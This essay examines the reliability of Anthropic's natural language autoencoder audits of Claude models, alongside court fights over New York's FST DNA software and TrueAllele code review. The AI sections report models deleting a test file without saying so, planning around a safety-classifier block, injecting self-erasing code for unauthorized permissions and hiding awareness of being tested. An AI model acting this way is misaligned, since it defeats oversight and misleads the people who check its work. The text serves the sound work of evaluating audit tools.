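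Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness from pairs of prompts in which one prompt described the situation as a test. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The card shows four transcripts that both methods flagged, each with a probe reading in the top 5%. Such cases would occur even if the two methods' results were unrelated, since about one in twenty of the verbalizer's hits would fall in the probe's top 5% by chance. The weak correlation might reflect a poor probe, a poor verbalizer or both, and without error rates a reader could not tell which.

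The tool's results also conflicted with those from sparse autoencoders. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. It deleted a test file that its changes had broken and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer's explanations referred to grading at about 10% of tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this", but Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. It trusted the verbalizer because it suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. That may be right, but the task's instructions said that most of the model's reward came from making the tests pass, so the verbalizer could have picked up the theme of grading from the text. Anthropic did not test whether the supposed thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

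In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Autoencoder features for evasion and secrecy were active, while the verbalizer's explanations described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that both were correct: the model knew it was bypassing a check but did not consider this wrong. Anthropic did not count either disagreement against the verbalizer.

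Much of the card's other evidence of misconduct does not depend on the tool. An early version of the model gained unauthorized permissions by injecting code into a configuration file, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. The transcript records all of this. The verbalizer added evidence about motive by describing the erasure as "cleanup to avoid detection", whereas the model had written in a code comment that the erasure was to keep later file comparisons clean. In another session, the model accidentally found the answer to its task, used it, and reasoned openly that its stated margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

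Anthropic's steering experiments did not need the verbalizer either. In these experiments, researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations and watch for changes in behaviour. When they suppressed directions linked to evaluation awareness in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly through cooperation with misuse, but stayed below the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.6. This is separate evidence that the model represented being tested and that the representation affected its behaviour. Other results were harder to predict from the directions' names. Steering toward calm or relaxed emotions made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse a risky action it had previously taken.

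### Anthropic's own tests of the tool

The May paper contained much of the validation that the system cards had lacked. Its most convincing case involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian before the user's message had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and when they searched, they found such examples. This is much better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the tool had led to a prediction that could have failed.

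Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations captured something that influenced the model. For the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words throughout an explanation. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model completed the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, the model usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one, because its instructions rewarded even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations made odd answers more common, and worked better than steering in a random direction. Outsiders would find this second experiment hard to repeat, since the original behaviour does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

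To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations indicated it. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never expressed any suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the figure was 26% for a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary user conversations. Rates were also low for user traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, which is a harder control than routine coding.

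They then tried to change how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations. The rewriting changed both the text and the model's suspicion, so these results cannot show which one affected the measurements. Steering is more informative because it leaves the prompt unchanged, and it moved the measurements in the expected direction. This shows that the tool can detect the concept of a test in the activations, but not whether the model believes it is being tested.

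In an evaluation where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer detected suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing. Even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the explanations did not mention it. The researchers therefore advise using the measurements only for comparison. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

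The closest available figure to a miss rate comes from an auditing benchmark that reused the chocolate-loving model from Anthropic's 2025 exercise. The model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits meant to exploit an automated grader's supposed errors, and an AI auditor had to find this underlying motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Even with the tool, then, a single attempt failed at least 85% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success 72–80% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The auditor also knew from the start that the model was misaligned, which a real auditor would not know.

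The result depended on where in the model the researchers applied the tool. They placed it just before the midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for grader errors. When they placed it two-thirds of the way through, the explanations often mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. They also placed the tools two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.6 and two other Claude models in their general evaluation.

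Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that the verbalizer made false claims about its source text at what they call a substantial rate, and that further training did not reduce this rate. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. But these checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. They do not measure how often the tool is wrong about what a model is thinking, which is what an auditor wants to know.

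### Starting the tool from false guesses

In July 2026, outside researchers tested the preliminary stage that Anthropic had left unstudied. They used Anthropic's code to train the tool on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had. The versions they trained differed only in the guesses that Claude wrote for the tool to learn from.

Training does remove irrelevant material. In one version, every guess ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training removed this sentence from all explanations within the first 100 of its 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to identify an activation. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of each guess, and within 200 steps only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city.

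The main training did not remove falsehoods. A version of the tool first trained on false statements that Claude wrote, each loosely related to its text, started the main training with a score of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal version. By the end the scores were 0.68 and 0.70, and someone who saw only these final scores would have thought the tools about equally good. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in both tools' explanations of 1,000 new passages, and found 99.3% of the falsely trained tool's claims implausible. The normal version did better, but the share of its claims that were plausible still fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

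The researchers suggest two reasons. First, a few accurate words may be enough for a good score, and Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else. A tool trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. Second, the false statements may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, like "ships" and "chess" in the earlier example.

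The finding may not fully apply to larger models. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tool, the researchers cite accuracies of 64% for claims about theme, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. That tool's reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of the researchers' own tool, so the score was a poor guide to accuracy in this comparison too.

### Better reconstruction with more invented claims

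*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four of the tools that Anthropic had released for open models with up to 70 billion parameters. An AI judge that saw an explanation but not the original text picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time, so the explanations contained a lot of information. Another judge compared each claim in the explanations with the text and found that 76–93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported.

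These percentages overstate the error rate for an auditor's purposes. If a model silently suspected a test, a correct explanation would mention that suspicion, and the judge could mark it as unsupported because it appears nowhere in the source text. But some of the errors are real. In one example, the source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation contained three different names, all wrong.

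Lek and colleagues also trained their own tools on three open models. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common. Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in its Claude tools, so the different results come from either the models or the methods of judging claims.

Part of the trouble, they argue, is that the score can ignore true information. Activations in these tools have length one, and for such vectors the smallest average error that a reconstructor can achieve is

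2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose that an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. Without an explanation, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. An explanation that truthfully says "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

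Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, which the reconstructor must remove. If the blurred copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" identifies the original as "right", so the verbalizer earns a reward for using it. The table shows the share of claims that were contradicted or unsupported.

| Model | Anthropic's released tool | Retrained in the usual way | Flow-NLA |
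|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as informative as before. The Flow-NLA improvement depended on outsiders knowing the original training objective. However, most claims in its explanations still lack support, and its reward does not require them to be true.

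### Claims that the score does not check

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) individually replaced 1,517 specific claims in the released Qwen tool's explanations with false alternatives and measured how much worse the reconstruction became each time. Only about 2% of the replacements made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected the reconstruction score, but masking its content words ruined the score. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend on the gist of an explanation and very little on its details.

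Dingeto also built small artificial models for which the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer makes false statements that the reconstructor has learned to interpret, such as using "ships" to mean dogs. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true statements but could make little use of the coded ones.

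Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, and they concluded there was little evidence of codes. Their test could detect a code that depended on exact wording or order, but probably not one made of false statements. If "about ships" stood for the activation for dogs, the French translation would still mean "about ships", and a reconstructor that can process French could still turn it into the activation for dogs. Training a second reconstructor is the more suitable control. However, Dingeto found codes of this kind only in the artificial models and attributes the Qwen tool's weakness to its reliance on gist.

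Dingeto's remedy is to change the audited model by adding small classifiers during its training. These keep facts chosen by the developers readable in the model's activations, so that a probe can later check what the verbalizer writes about them. On a model with 160 million parameters, such a probe could still detect false claims after an adversary had edited the explanations to be false but score well on reconstruction, while an ordinary probe did no better than chance. The remedy covers only facts that developers choose in advance, and an auditor would not know which hidden goal to choose.

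### Known faults and new ones

Anthropic had already disclosed the general form of most of these problems.

| Problem | What Anthropic disclosed | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|
| Invented details | A warning in April and tests in May | At least 76% of claims lacked support in four released tools |
| Bias from Claude's initial guesses | A note in May that it had not studied this carefully | False guesses produced false explanations with nearly the same score |
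| Effect of training on false claims | A roughly constant rate in Claude tools | A rising rate in open models |
| Weak link between score and single claims | Noisy results when it deleted claims | A noticeable effect for only about 2% of specific claims |
| Private codes | Little evidence of them after paraphrasing | Codes made of false statements in artificial models |

None of this shows that the audits reached wrong conclusions. The outside tests used open or artificial models because Anthropic did not release the autoencoders for Claude. According to Lek and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluation code is not public either. Anthropic's auditors also looked for repeated themes in the explanations, and both the company's tests and Dingeto's found themes more reliable than details. The evidence of misconduct in transcripts does not depend on the autoencoders. The figures for unspoken evaluation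 awareness and the claims about hidden reasoning on grading are less certain, because they depend on statements about a model's thoughts, and nobody has measured how often those statements are wrong.

Anthropic could have run all the outside tests privately. It had the code and far more computing power, and it had noted the problem with the initial guesses in an appendix. Publication brought in people who made that problem their main project. The first outside tests took two to three months, so even if Anthropic had published the method with the Opus 4.6 card in February, the results would have arrived around the time of the Mythos Preview card or later.

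If Anthropic had reported even a rough rate of false claims alongside the 7.6% in April, readers would have known to treat that figure as a comparison and not as a count of the model's suspicions. Anthropic could have done this without revealing how it trained the tool.

Anthropic has kept using the tool. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to check for unspoken evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits, and the later audit of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used a natural language autoencoder to examine flagged transcripts. Anthropic also said in May that the tool was too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and that its researchers try to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

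## New York's DNA software and its undisclosed function

For about three months in 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could examine its natural language autoencoders. New York City's medical examiner kept the code of its DNA software, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), from outsiders for more than five years, while prosecutors used the results in criminal cases. The office had publicly described the software and tested it on samples from known contributors. In 2016, a defence expert read the code and found a function that the office had added after the tests and that the description did not mention.

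### From a DNA mixture to a single number

New York's analysts examined 15 standard locations in a person's DNA. At each location a short pattern repeats, and the number of repeats varies between people. A person inherits one variant (allele) from each parent, so a clean sample from one person shows at most two variants per location. Together, the variants at all 15 locations form a profile so rare that it practically identifies its source.

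A gun that several people have handled may carry a mixture of their DNA. Two people can leave up to four variants at a location and three people up to six, and nothing shows which variants came from the same person. Small or old samples add random errors, in which a contributor's variant fails to appear (drop-out) or a stray one appears (drop-in). Analysts used to report that a suspect "could not be excluded" from a mixture without giving a figure for how many other people would fit equally well, as Judge Mark Dwyer explains in *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson*, a 2019 ruling on FST.

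Probabilistic genotyping software replaces such phrases with a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(*E* | *H*p) / P(*E* | *H*d)

Here *E* is the set of variants that the laboratory found. The prosecution's hypothesis, *H*p, is that the suspect and perhaps one unknown person left the DNA, and the defence's hypothesis, *H*d, is that two unknown people did. Calculating these probabilities requires the frequency of each variant in the population and the rates of drop-out and drop-in. A ratio above 1 counts as an inclusion, meaning evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts as an exclusion.

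FST calculated a ratio for each location and multiplied them:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₅

Because the ratios are multiplied, one location can offset several others. In an invented example with three locations, ratios of 4, 5 and 0.1 multiply to 2. Without the third location, the result would be 20. The office also translated ratios into words for juries, describing support as "limited" up to 10, "moderate" up to 100, "strong" up to 1,000 and "very strong" above that, with matching terms for ratios below 1. Losing the third location would therefore turn limited support for the prosecution into moderate support. FST ran the calculation four times, using variant frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations, and the office reported only the lowest of the four ratios as a precaution in the defendant's favour.

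The correct likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture is unknown, even when the mixture was made in a laboratory. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, point out that confidence in such software therefore depends on its model and on how well it is programmed. Researchers validating the software can count how often the ratio falls on the wrong side of 1, but they can't show that a reported ratio of 156 should have been 40.

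### What outsiders could see

The office tested FST on 439 mixtures, each containing DNA from two or three known people. It compared each mixture with its contributors and with 1,246 people who had not contributed. New York's Commission on Forensic Science, which oversees the state's crime laboratories, approved the program based on this study. Between 2011 and 2017 the office used it in about 1,350 cases, including some for police forces as far away as Montana and Texas.

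Outsiders knew that FST existed and could read a published account of its design, but they did not have the full validation data until 2012, when the office gave them to one defence team after litigation. The data came on paper, and the team scanned and partly transcribed them. The office called the code proprietary and refused to release it even under a protective order, a court order that would have let named experts inspect the code but forbidden them to disclose it.

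Experts made serious criticisms of FST before the undisclosed function was found. In 2015 Dwyer excluded FST evidence from two cases after hearing experts argue over the program's design, though most other New York judges continued to admit it. FST estimated drop-out from the total quantity of DNA in a sample, whereas most other programs used the strength of the signal for each variant. The office had validated FST on clean laboratory samples, although DNA at crime scenes degrades. It had also based its drop-out statistics for Asian people on three individuals. But none of the seven disputed points Dwyer lists concerns the function later found in the code.

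Outsiders could also catch some mistakes in the program's use without seeing its code. In September 2015 a Legal Aid lawyer asked which laboratory method the office had used on a stain from a pair of trousers. Within days the office realised that the sample contained only 72 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, below the 100 picograms for which it had validated FST with that method. Neither the analyst nor the reviewer had noticed, according to the New York City Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Root Cause Analysis Report* (2015), and the office changed its finding to "inconclusive".

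Outsiders needed a working copy of the program to answer other questions. FST's result depended on how many people the analyst thought had contributed DNA, and outsiders could not rerun it with a different number. In one of Dwyer's cases, the office assumed three contributors to the DNA on a gun and reported a ratio of 52.4 million. When the office reanalysed the mixture with STRmix, the commercial program that replaced FST, it concluded that there were four contributors, more than either program could handle.

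### United States v. Johnson

A federal prosecution for gun possession led to the code's disclosure. Police had found two guns in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that FST gave a ratio of 156 for Johnson's DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to require the office to give the defence its code, under a protective order.

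Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist and engineer at a private forensics firm in Ohio, reviewed the software. He found that it could remove whole locations from the calculation without notifying the user, and concluded that people should seriously question whether it behaved correctly. The protective order prevented Adams from discussing the details, and the court blacked out parts of his affidavit before releasing it. According to ProPublica, Christopher Flood, one of Johnson's lawyers, told the judge that the critique "affects every result that has ever been produced by that software". Neither scientists nor other defendants could test that claim.

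In September 2017 ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order. The medical examiner's office did not object. Its general counsel wrote that the office stood behind FST and that the redactions had worsened public misunderstanding of the code. Caproni unsealed the code in October, and ProPublica published it. By then the office had stopped using FST for new cases.

### What the function did

FST had gone into use in April 2011, and the office withdrew it almost immediately because it had produced a negative likelihood ratio. That is impossible, since probabilities cannot be negative. A witness from the office later blamed some unrelated maintenance, according to Judge Geiger's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022). The office had parts of the program rewritten and resumed casework that June or July. The function that Adams found, named CheckFrequencyForRemoval, was among the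 changes. It works as follows:

1. For each location, it lists every variant that appeared in any laboratory run of the sample.
2. It adds up the frequencies of those variants in one of the four reference populations.
3. If the sum is 97% or more, it marks the location for removal. Otherwise it tries the next population.
4. Once it has checked every location, it deletes the marked ones from the evidence, from the suspect's profile and from the profiles of any known contributors.
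5. FST then multiplies the ratios for the locations that remain.

One population is enough to trigger a removal, and the location then disappears from all four calculations.

The frequencies of the variants at a location should never add up to more than 100%, but in FST they sometimes did. Matthews and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including stray variants from repeated laboratory runs and the minimum frequency that the program assigned to rare variants. Subtracting such a sum from 100% to find the combined frequency of all other variants gives a negative number, which may be how the impossible ratio arose. Removing the location avoids the impossible ratio but doesn't correct the frequencies.

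If the variants at a location in a mixture have a combined frequency of 97%, the function removes that location whether or not a suspect's variants are among them. The chance that both of a random person's variants are among them is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, so a fit is weak evidence against a suspect. But about 6% of people have at least one variant that the mixture lacks, and for them the removed location may be good evidence that they did not contribute.

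### The same number of errors in different cases

With the code public, Matthews and colleagues could measure the function's effect by running the program with and without it on the office's 439 validation mixtures. The function removed at least one location in 104 of them, or 23.7%. Flood's claim about every result covered all of Adams's critique, but this function did not affect more than three-quarters of the mixtures.

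They first compared the mixtures with their true contributors, which gave 1,245 results. Of these, 36 moved to a different verbal category. According to the paper's table, 24 moved toward exclusion, which would have helped a guilty defendant, and 12 moved toward inclusion. Three correct inclusions became false exclusions, and one false exclusion became a correct inclusion.

One test simulated innocent suspects by comparing each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed DNA to it, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. Turning the function on changed four exclusions and one inconclusive result into false inclusions, and changed five false inclusions into exclusions. The total number of false inclusions was therefore 23 with the function on or off.

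| Result | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| True contributors wrongly excluded, of 1,245 | 255 | 257 |
| Non-contributors wrongly included, of 28,000 | 23 | 23 |
| Of those 23, "moderate" support or stronger | 5 | 9 |

For the people in those ten comparisons, the function determined whether the evidence counted against them. Comparing only the overall rates of false inclusion would not have revealed this effect, because the rate was about 0.08% in both versions. All four exclusions that became false inclusions fell into the weakest category, "limited" support, but the inconclusive result became "moderate" support, and several existing false inclusions also moved up a category.

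In a later version of their paper, Matthews and colleagues say that the function "skewed results toward false inclusion" for people whose DNA was absent. They base this on plots of all four ratios for each comparison. The table of categories uses only the lowest ratio, as the office's reports did, and does not show this skew. Among people whose DNA was absent, 73 results moved toward exclusion and 43 toward inclusion. That fits the calculation above, since removing a location takes away weak evidence against most people and stronger evidence in favour of a few.

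Matthews and colleagues also contrast their false inclusion rate of 0.08% with the 0.03% in the office's validation study. The function cannot explain that gap, because their rate was the same with the function off. A more likely reason is that they chose mixtures to trigger the function. Those mixtures contain many common variants, so they fit more people.

Changes were concentrated among ratios between 0.001 and 1,000, where 17.5% of the results for true contributors moved to a different category. Johnson's ratio of 156 was in this range, but his ratio of 66 million was far above it. With the function on, the program placed 62 true contributors in the "strong" category, five of whom would have been in another category with it off. The same was true of two of the 855 in the "very strong" category. These rates come from laboratory mixtures and do not show whether the function affected Johnson's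 results.

### A repair or a change of method

The office did not tell the state commission about the function. In June 2017 Eugene Lien, a senior member of the office's DNA laboratory, stated in an affidavit that the change had not affected the program's methodology and therefore did not need the commission's approval. The commission's DNA Subcommittee, the panel of scientists that had recommended FST in 2010, agreed that December. After reviewing more than 1,700 pages of documents, it wrote that the office had checked the new versions adequately and did not need to validate them again.

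Whenever the office changed FST, it compared the old and new versions on only a few samples. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) report in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* that the 2011 check used twelve samples. Two of them triggered the function, and each lost one location. The office added four samples in 2013, none of which triggered the function.

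Such a check could confirm that the program no longer produced impossible ratios, but it could show little about the effect on defendants. The 104 affected validation mixtures account for roughly 300 of the comparisons with true contributors, so about one in eight of those comparisons changed category. A check of two affected samples, with two or three contributors each, could easily find no change in category. Among non-contributors, ten results in 28,000 changed to or from a false inclusion, and only a very large test would find such changes.

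The office could have run that test privately. It had the mixtures, the profiles of non-contributors and both versions of the program, and it knew about the function because it had commissioned it. Matthews and colleagues later did the work with some scripts and one virtual computer. But because the function was secret, only the people who had made the change could decide whether it was important enough to measure or report.

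Buckleton and Curran (2020) set out to correct the public account in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*. John Buckleton is a pioneer of probabilistic genotyping from New Zealand. He and Curran describe the same rule as the critics do, which removes a locus if the sum passes 0.97 in any of the four populations, but they disagree with the critics about its significance. By then, both sides could at least argue about the same published code.

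The critics who made the 2019 measurements included Adams and two public defenders, who had reason to look for deliberate bias, but they found "no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage the defense". They blamed sloppy fixes and a system that gave nobody an incentive to disclose them. The figures are consistent with that explanation, since a function meant to help prosecutors is unlikely to have pushed most of the affected true contributors toward exclusion.

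### State v. Rochat

In January 2022 a New Jersey appeals court overturned a murder conviction partly because of FST. A jury had convicted Daniel Rochat of killing Barbara Vernieri, a family friend who worked for his father. Investigators swabbed a kitchen sink in a condominium that Rochat used, and one swab yielded 25 picograms of mixed DNA. An expert told the jury that the mixture was 71.2 million times more likely to have come from Vernieri and an unknown person than from two unknown people. This result linked Vernieri, but not Rochat, to the sink. FST favoured an unknown person over Rochat as the second contributor by 575 to 1.

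In New Jersey criminal cases, prosecutors must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts a new technique. In 2018, a trial judge found that FST met this standard, citing the office's validation work and the state's approvals. Geiger, writing for the appeals court, disagreed. No organisation except the medical examiner's office had used or examined FST. The court held that a developer's internal validation of its own proprietary software cannot establish general acceptance, and that the DNA Subcommittee's approval was not enough by itself. It also rejected the office's technique for testing very small amounts of DNA, and ordered a new trial.

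The ruling is about who had examined the program. The court did not decide whether the program's answer was wrong or whether the function had removed any location from the sink sample. It quoted an earlier New Jersey decision stating that the review of the code showed that FST "was overestimating the likelihood of guilt". The measurements do not support that as a general description of the function, because false inclusions neither rose nor fell. In the 2023 New York case *People v Burrus*, the defence was still contesting the use of FST on DNA from a killing in 1980.

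### The validated program and the program in use

The state commission approved one version of FST in 2010, but from mid-2011 the office used another under the same name. Even if the validation study was accurate in every detail, it described only the approved version. The office's scientists described the study in a peer-reviewed journal in 2012, but reviewers without the code could not have known that the program in use now skipped some locations. The defence team that received the validation data that year could not have learned this from the data either, because they came from tests of the earlier version.

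Publishing the code has not completely closed this gap. ProPublica published the source code of version 2.5, but the code of the version the commission approved was still unpublished when Matthews and colleagues ran their tests. They imitated the approved version by switching off the one function they knew about, so their comparison would not have detected any other differences between the two versions.

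The miss rate of an interpretability audit is likewise measured on one version of the audit. If a developer publishes the design and an honest miss rate, then changes the software to fix an error, the published rate may no longer apply. To rely on it, a reader of a system card would need to know which version the developer validated, which version produced the clean audit, and what changed in between. A developer can disclose all of this without releasing the code, but only if its staff recognise a change as worth reporting. The staff of the medical examiner's office did not think their change was worth reporting, and their oversight panel later agreed.

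## TrueAllele and STRmix: can output tests replace code review?

TrueAllele and STRmix are commercial programs that do the same kind of work as FST, and both remain in use. Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company co-founded by Mark Perlin, owns TrueAllele. A forensic science institute in New Zealand and another in South Australia developed STRmix. Outsiders can read how both programs are meant to work, but the developers show the source code only under confidentiality terms. A defence expert discovered FST's undisclosed function by reading its code, and courts have had to decide whether a program that performs well on test samples needs the same review.

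### Two meanings of "validated"

Cybergenetics holds that tests on samples of known origin, like those in FST's validation study, establish that a program is reliable. It cites more than forty validation studies, eight of them in peer-reviewed journals, and points out that none needed or used the source code. It also lets either side in a case test TrueAllele. By the company's count, reported in The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), courts in 14 states had admitted TrueAllele's results, and 20 recent defence attempts to obtain the code had failed.

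Software engineers who testify for the defence reply that such tests show only how the program behaved on the samples tested. *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020) calls TrueAllele "a black box". Heimdahl and Matthews later told a New Jersey court that software like TrueAllele is non-continuous, so correct answers on one set of samples do not guarantee correct answers on different samples. They want independent experts to check that the code carries out the published method.

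In *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*, Matthews and Adams, who found the function in FST, describe what such a check involves. In a static inspection, reviewers read the code and run tools that search it for common mistakes. In a dynamic inspection, they run the program a line at a time and watch how its values change. Adams and Matthews consider hidden errors especially likely in DNA software because it is complex, has few users and gives answers that analysts can't easily check by hand.

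Part of the disagreement is about what "validated" means. A DNA laboratory calls a program validated once it gives acceptable results on known samples. Software engineers also expect records of what the program was supposed to do, how its makers designed it and how they tested each part. TrueAllele could meet the laboratory's standard but not the engineers', even if it never gave a wrong answer. Without those records, though, wrong answers would be harder to rule out.

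The engineers also object to who ran the tests. They told the New Jersey court that 35 of 36 TrueAllele studies involved law enforcement agencies or current or former employees of Cybergenetics.

### State v. Pickett

Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett and another man of firing into a crowd in Jersey City in 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and a ski mask that police had recovered. New Jersey courts had not yet accepted the program, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists in the field generally accepted it. Perlin testified for two days. The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him, and the judge refused.

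In February 2021, the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*. It ordered the trial judge to give the defence the code under a protective order, along with records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes. The ruling covers hearings on the reliability of new DNA software, and only defendants who show a particular need can get the code. Judges must weigh the expert evidence for disclosure, how specific the request is, how to protect the company's intellectual property and anything unusual about the case.

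The court first considered who had produced the evidence. Perlin was an author of six of the seven TrueAllele studies then published in peer-reviewed journals, and the seventh acknowledged his professional guidance. The court relied on a 2016 report from the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In the passages the court quotes, the advisers accepted that developers should test their own methods, but said that establishing validity also requires evaluation by groups that did not develop them. They said evaluators should determine whether the method is valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. The court said that nobody had done the second for TrueAllele. An outside group could provide some of this evidence by testing results, so the advisers' recommendation supports independent evaluation more directly than it supports reading code.

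The court also discounted the eighteen earlier decisions that had refused access. In 2012 a Pennsylvania court, the first to consider TrueAllele's admissibility, relied on two studies without mentioning that Perlin had co-written both. Later courts cited that decision without re-examining the studies, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". Their objection applies to any count of favourable rulings, because courts that rely on the same testimony provide much less evidence than the same number of separate tests.

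Finally, the court argued that a breathalyser's reading can be checked with a blood test, but nobody can check a likelihood ratio against a true value. In an earlier case, New Jersey's Supreme Court had made the breathalyser manufacturer Draeger disclose its code, and outside analysts found significant errors. The court reasoned that such a review is even more necessary for a program whose answers nobody can verify directly.

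Some of the court's other examples were weaker. It claimed that FST's function overestimated the likelihood of guilt, which the measurements don't establish. It also said that independent analysts had found errors in STRmix's code, which STRmix's developers deny.

### The terms of access

Cybergenetics had offered to show Pickett's expert the code, but on terms that would have made a review nearly useless. The expert would have had to read it under supervision on a company-supplied computer and take notes by hand, without being able to run it. Any breach would have carried automatic liability of $1 million, and the defence would have needed $3 million of insurance.

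TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that a person would need eight and a half years to read them at ten lines an hour. Adams and Matthews cite a study of code reviews that puts an effective rate at about 200 lines an hour, which would reduce the task to 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work. They also say that reviewers of such a program use tools to find the parts that matter instead of reading it from start to finish. The company's terms would have ruled out those tools.

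The appeals court compared these terms with a California federal court's model protective order for patent cases, in which rival companies may have large sums at stake. The model order sets no automatic payment for a breach and allows reviewers to print parts of the code. The defence's proposal would have barred reviewers with an interest in competing software and made breaches punishable by civil and criminal sanctions. The court called those protections reasonable but left the details to the trial judge.

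The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, and a motion for leave to appeal followed three weeks later. *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings, records no later step in the case and no result from a code review. Other courts on the list generally did not follow New Jersey, and a Georgia court refused access as recently as February 2026.

### What the Ellis review left unknown

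Defence experts did review TrueAllele's code, under a protective order, in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal gun case in Pittsburgh. Cybergenetics had calculated that the DNA on a gun was 21.4 trillion times more probable if Lafon Ellis had contributed to it than if a random African American person had. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania recorded in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021) that the company was unwilling to disclose the code, although prosecutors had proposed a protective order. Matthews (2022), in *Litigating DNA Software Panel*, describes Ellis as the first federal case in which a court ordered disclosure. The case ended in a guilty plea after the experts' review.

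The public record does not show what the Ellis experts found. The clearest account is a footnote in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), a ruling of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania. One of the Ellis experts later testified for Anderson, another defendant in a gun case. The expert had wanted more access than the Ellis court gave, and identified no specific fault in TrueAllele from that review. Anderson's lawyers did not ask the Ellis court to relax its order so that the expert could report any.

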